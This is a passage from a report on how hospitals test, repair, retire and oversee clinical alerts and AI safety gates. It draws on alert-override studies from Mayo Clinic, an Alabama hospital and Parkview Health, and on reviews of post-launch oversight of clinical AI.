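Staff may also object to being deceived. The hospital can tell them beforehand that the queue contains test cases, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has answered. But reviewers who know this may assume a bizarre order is a test and take it less seriously, so they need a firm instruction to treat every case as real. If managers use the results for discipline, staff will try to recognize the tests instead of reading every case carefully.

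The method works only for people who review an AI's drafts, because a clinician writing an order for the patient in the room would immediately notice another patient's order.

### Deciding what needs repair

Before changing the gate, a hospital should measure both the share of warnings that are correct (the positive predictive value) and how often clinicians act on the correct ones. The gate needs repair if most warnings are wrong. But if clinicians are ignoring warnings that are mostly right, showing fewer could leave patients less safe. AI Consult's red alerts were mostly sound, so coaching, better timing or more time per visit were more likely to help.

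When the gate is at fault, the repairs below run from the one that gives up least protection to the one that gives up most:

1. Check for a malfunction.
2. Narrow the trigger, so that the warning appears for fewer patients.
3. Send the warning to someone better placed to act on it.
4. Weaken the stop.
5. Retire the warning.

The order of these steps is a suggestion. A hospital can skip a step that clearly doesn't apply, but it should not retire a warning that would be useful if fixed.

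### Checking for a malfunction

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic searched for faulty alerts. Its hospitals had about 1,500 different pop-up alerts, which interrupted staff 3.7 million times in the first half of 2023. The team ranked the alerts by how often staff took no action, and plotted each alert's daily count to find any that had suddenly become more or less frequent. It then repeated the analysis by hospital, department and role.

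Just 11 of the 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. A hospital can therefore make a large difference without reviewing everything. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff discussed the worst alerts in a single session, and identified faults that a count alone would not reveal:

- One alert told doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medicines. It often fired because the doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff took no action on 99% of about 303,000 alerts.
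- Another asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission, and offered no button for the next step. Staff took no action on 98% of about 141,000 alerts.

Eight of the 11 alerts had been firing at a steady rate, but the rate for the other three had risen sharply. One of these three warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. This alert surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10% of all overrides.

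The panel wasn't familiar with this alert, so the team interviewed technical staff and clinicians. The technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to the software. But Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and changed its precautions. Many of the bedside nurses at that site were new, and they considered infection surveillance outside their job. The designers had built the alert for infection control staff and only later extended it to nurses.

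An AI gate could fail in the same way. A new hospital policy, a new test or a different group of patients could make its warnings wrong even if its code hasn't changed. The people who run the gate therefore need to hear about these changes as well as changes in software.

Mayo's ranking also misses alerts that have silently stopped working, because it looks for alerts that people often override. The hospital should set a separate alarm for any warning whose count falls to zero, and regularly run a few known errors through the gate to confirm that it still detects them.

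### Narrowing the trigger

A narrower trigger might prevent many allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7% of the alerts. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

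In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of all alerts because these patients probably tolerate the drug.

The lower figure, 52%, is a much safer basis for suppressing alerts than the higher one because it covers patients who received the drug after someone had recorded the allergy. The other 18% had received it only before then. For some of them, that dose may have caused the reaction that was recorded, so suppressing their alerts could repeat the harm. Even the 52% may not all have tolerated the drug, since the study did not check what happened after the earlier doses.

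Removing alerts might not be enough to get prescribers to read the rest, either. When the patient had no record of receiving the drug before, prescribers still overrode 98.8% of the alerts. If the hospital removed the whole 70%, about 30,000 alerts a year would remain and the override rate would barely change at first. Either most of the remaining alerts are useless too, or prescribers dismiss them out of habit. Masud and colleagues consider habit a possible explanation. Doctors at the hospital told them informally that prescribers often expect the alert and choose a meaningless reason for overriding it. After narrowing a trigger, a hospital therefore has to tell staff what changed and check whether they start reading the remaining warnings.

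Nobody has yet tested this filter in practice, but an AI gate could use a similar one. Before suppressing a warning, the gate could require that the patient received the same drug after the allergy was recorded, that the notes mention no reaction afterward, and that the recorded reaction was not life-threatening.

### Rerouting a warning or weakening the stop

For the isolation alert, Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended replacing the pop-up with a silent list sent only to infection control staff. Those staff can check the whole list at once and phone the ward when a patient needs different precautions. The paper gives no figures from after the change, so it is unknown whether more patients received the right precautions.

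Rerouting warnings moves the work to someone else. If infection control has two people and the list grows by 200 patients a day, the warnings will go unread there instead. Before rerouting them, the hospital should calculate waiting times the same way it does for escalations.

Weakening a stop is riskier because a less intrusive warning may achieve little or nothing, as happened with the silent notice about suicide risk at Vanderbilt. A hospital that turns a pop-up into a notice should compare the two on different units before making the change everywhere. If the notice has no effect, keeping it adds clutter and gives a false sense of protection.

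Regulations limit these choices. About half of the interruptions the Mayo team examined related to regulatory or compliance requirements, such as documenting a blood transfusion. The hospital can't drop the requirement, but it can check whether the rule requires a pop-up or only a record.

### Retiring a warning

Parkview Health, a US health system, has made it easier to remove alerts. In *234*, a SeamlessMD podcast episode, Parkview's associate chief medical information officer, Hasan Ahmad, describes an alert that fired 94,000 times in six months, or more than 500 times a day, and led to action 1% of the time. Parkview removed or restructured alerts that weren't changing what clinicians did, which cut interruptive alerts by roughly 25%, or more than 100,000 a month.

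Ahmad explains that hospitals find it hard to remove alerts because whoever switches one off can imagine being blamed for the worst possible outcome, while nobody gets into trouble for an alert that fires too often. Often the person who asked for the alert has left, and nobody else has the authority to remove it.

Parkview gives every alert two owners. A technical owner checks that it works, and a clinical or operational owner is accountable for its intended result. Each new alert starts with a definition of success and failure. Staff check it after 30 and 60 days, and retire it if it still isn't working after 90 days. A committee that includes clinicians has explicit authority to retire older alerts.

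A low action rate justifies investigating an alert but not retiring it. The 5% of alerts that clinicians act on may include those for the patients the alert exists to protect, so Ahmad's argument that alerts overridden 95% of the time protect nobody is too strong. At a 1% action rate, 94,000 alerts still led to about 940 actions. The hospital loses nothing by removing the alert if these were routine clicks, but it should narrow the trigger instead if even a few stopped a fatal dose. A reviewer could find out by reading 100 of the 940 cases.

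None of these three projects shows whether patients stay as safe when a hospital removes alerts. Parkview monitored safety during the cuts, and Ahmad reports that "nothing bad happened", but the episode gives no figures on patients' outcomes. SeamlessMD also sells software to hospitals. Mayo reported no outcomes after its recommended change, and the Alabama team has only proposed its filter.

A hospital can collect better evidence by retiring an alert in stages. It first switches the alert off on a few randomly chosen units, where the rule keeps running in shadow mode. Reviewers then compare outcomes for patients who would have triggered the alert with outcomes for patients on units that still have it.

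Even if reviewers check 1,000 such cases and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. For an alert that fires 94,000 times in six months, that rate would mean up to about 280 harmful cases. The hospital therefore needs to check many more cases for a warning about a deadly error than for one about missing paperwork.

Repairs need testing as well. Wu and colleagues would rerun stored past proposals through the gate after every change to its rules. Clinicians would review any newly blocked proposals, and a named person would have to approve any newly allowed ones. This takes little effort and can find repairs that remove real alarms along with false ones, but it covers only situations that have already occurred.

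### Who keeps watching after launch

Finding ignored warnings and repairing the gate requires someone to keep checking it after the project team has moved on. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch.

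Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears once the software goes live is stronger than the finding supports, because a study can leave out oversight that existed, particularly if it ended soon after launch. Some organizations do continue oversight. Penda's coaches and clinical leaders reviewed red warnings for months after launch and changed both the tool and the training.

Other evidence suggests that hospitals plan the launch better than what follows. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in the UK's National Health Service. At launch, plans for monitoring the tools and for when to stop using them were less complete than the work on procurement and data protection. Two deployments are too few to generalize from, and the researchers did not test whether different people would score the checklist the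 same way.

A hospital has the most power to demand oversight before it signs the contract. Before any AI tool goes live, Ahmad wants to know who owns it and what numbers would count as success and failure. He also wants the contract to require the vendor to supply monitoring data, and he wants a named person at the hospital to review it. For a safety gate, the data should include every warning the clinician saw, how the clinician responded, and which version of the model produced the warning. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a fall in appropriate responses began with the staff or with a software update.
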